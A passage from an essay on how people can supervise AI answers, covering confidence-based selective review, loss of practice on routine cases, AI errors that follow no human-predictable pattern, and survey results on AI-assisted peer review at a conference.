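Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 answers it is least confident about. A reviewer who reads only those 100 can find 40 errors, and has a good reason to stay alert because 40% of what they read is wrong. If checking costs $1 an answer, the bonus needed per error found falls from $20 to $2.50. The other ten errors are among the 900 answers that nobody reads, and an organisation has to decide whether to accept them.

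Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found experimental support for dividing cases between AI and people. People put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. Since people tend to adopt wrong answers they have seen, it may be safer to have them record their own answers before they see the AI's.

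Selective review also gives people less practice with routine cases. Bainbridge observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Newcomers learn from routine cases, and experienced people rely on them to keep a sense of what normal work looks like. An organisation that automates these cases may have to provide practice in another way. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift.

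### Errors that follow no pattern

Selective review works only if something indicates where the errors are. Suppose a second AI also gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, but its errors are spread evenly and its confidence is no lower when it is wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 answers will find about five errors, and would have to read 800 to find 40. Even if the AI made half as many errors, finding 80% of them would still mean reading 800 answers.

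People can often guess where a colleague will make mistakes. The main hypothesis of *Human Learning about AI* (2024) is that people judge AI in the same way, by the features of a task that matter for human performance. A supervisor who does this will read answers to hard questions closely and skim answers to easy ones. This is a poor strategy for an AI that can prove a theorem but get an easy question wrong because of an irrelevant detail, such as the size of some kiwis.

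An AI with a shallow understanding could therefore be harder to oversee, contrary to the depth argument. A system that relies on thousands of narrow rules may fail wherever those rules leave a gap, and a person wouldn't necessarily recognise those cases as difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues' comparison offers some support, since what people found harder was not generally harder for most of the models, though it was for two of the strongest.

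The shallow system's errors may be obvious to anyone who reads them. A person who understands medicine will immediately notice a dose a thousand times too high if they open the right page, but their understanding doesn't tell them which page to open. Experience may not help much with that either. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, people learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

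Being able to predict an AI's errors helps a supervisor most, and this depends on more than how deeply the AI understands. Although BERT's understanding was shallow, researchers could predict when it would fail once they knew it was relying on words such as "not". The decisions of a system with a deep understanding can also be hard to judge, as when grandmasters mistook some of AlphaZero's good ideas for wasted moves.

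An AI that makes different mistakes from people can still be useful as a second reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who took part in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI, a large AI conference. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. But only 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.
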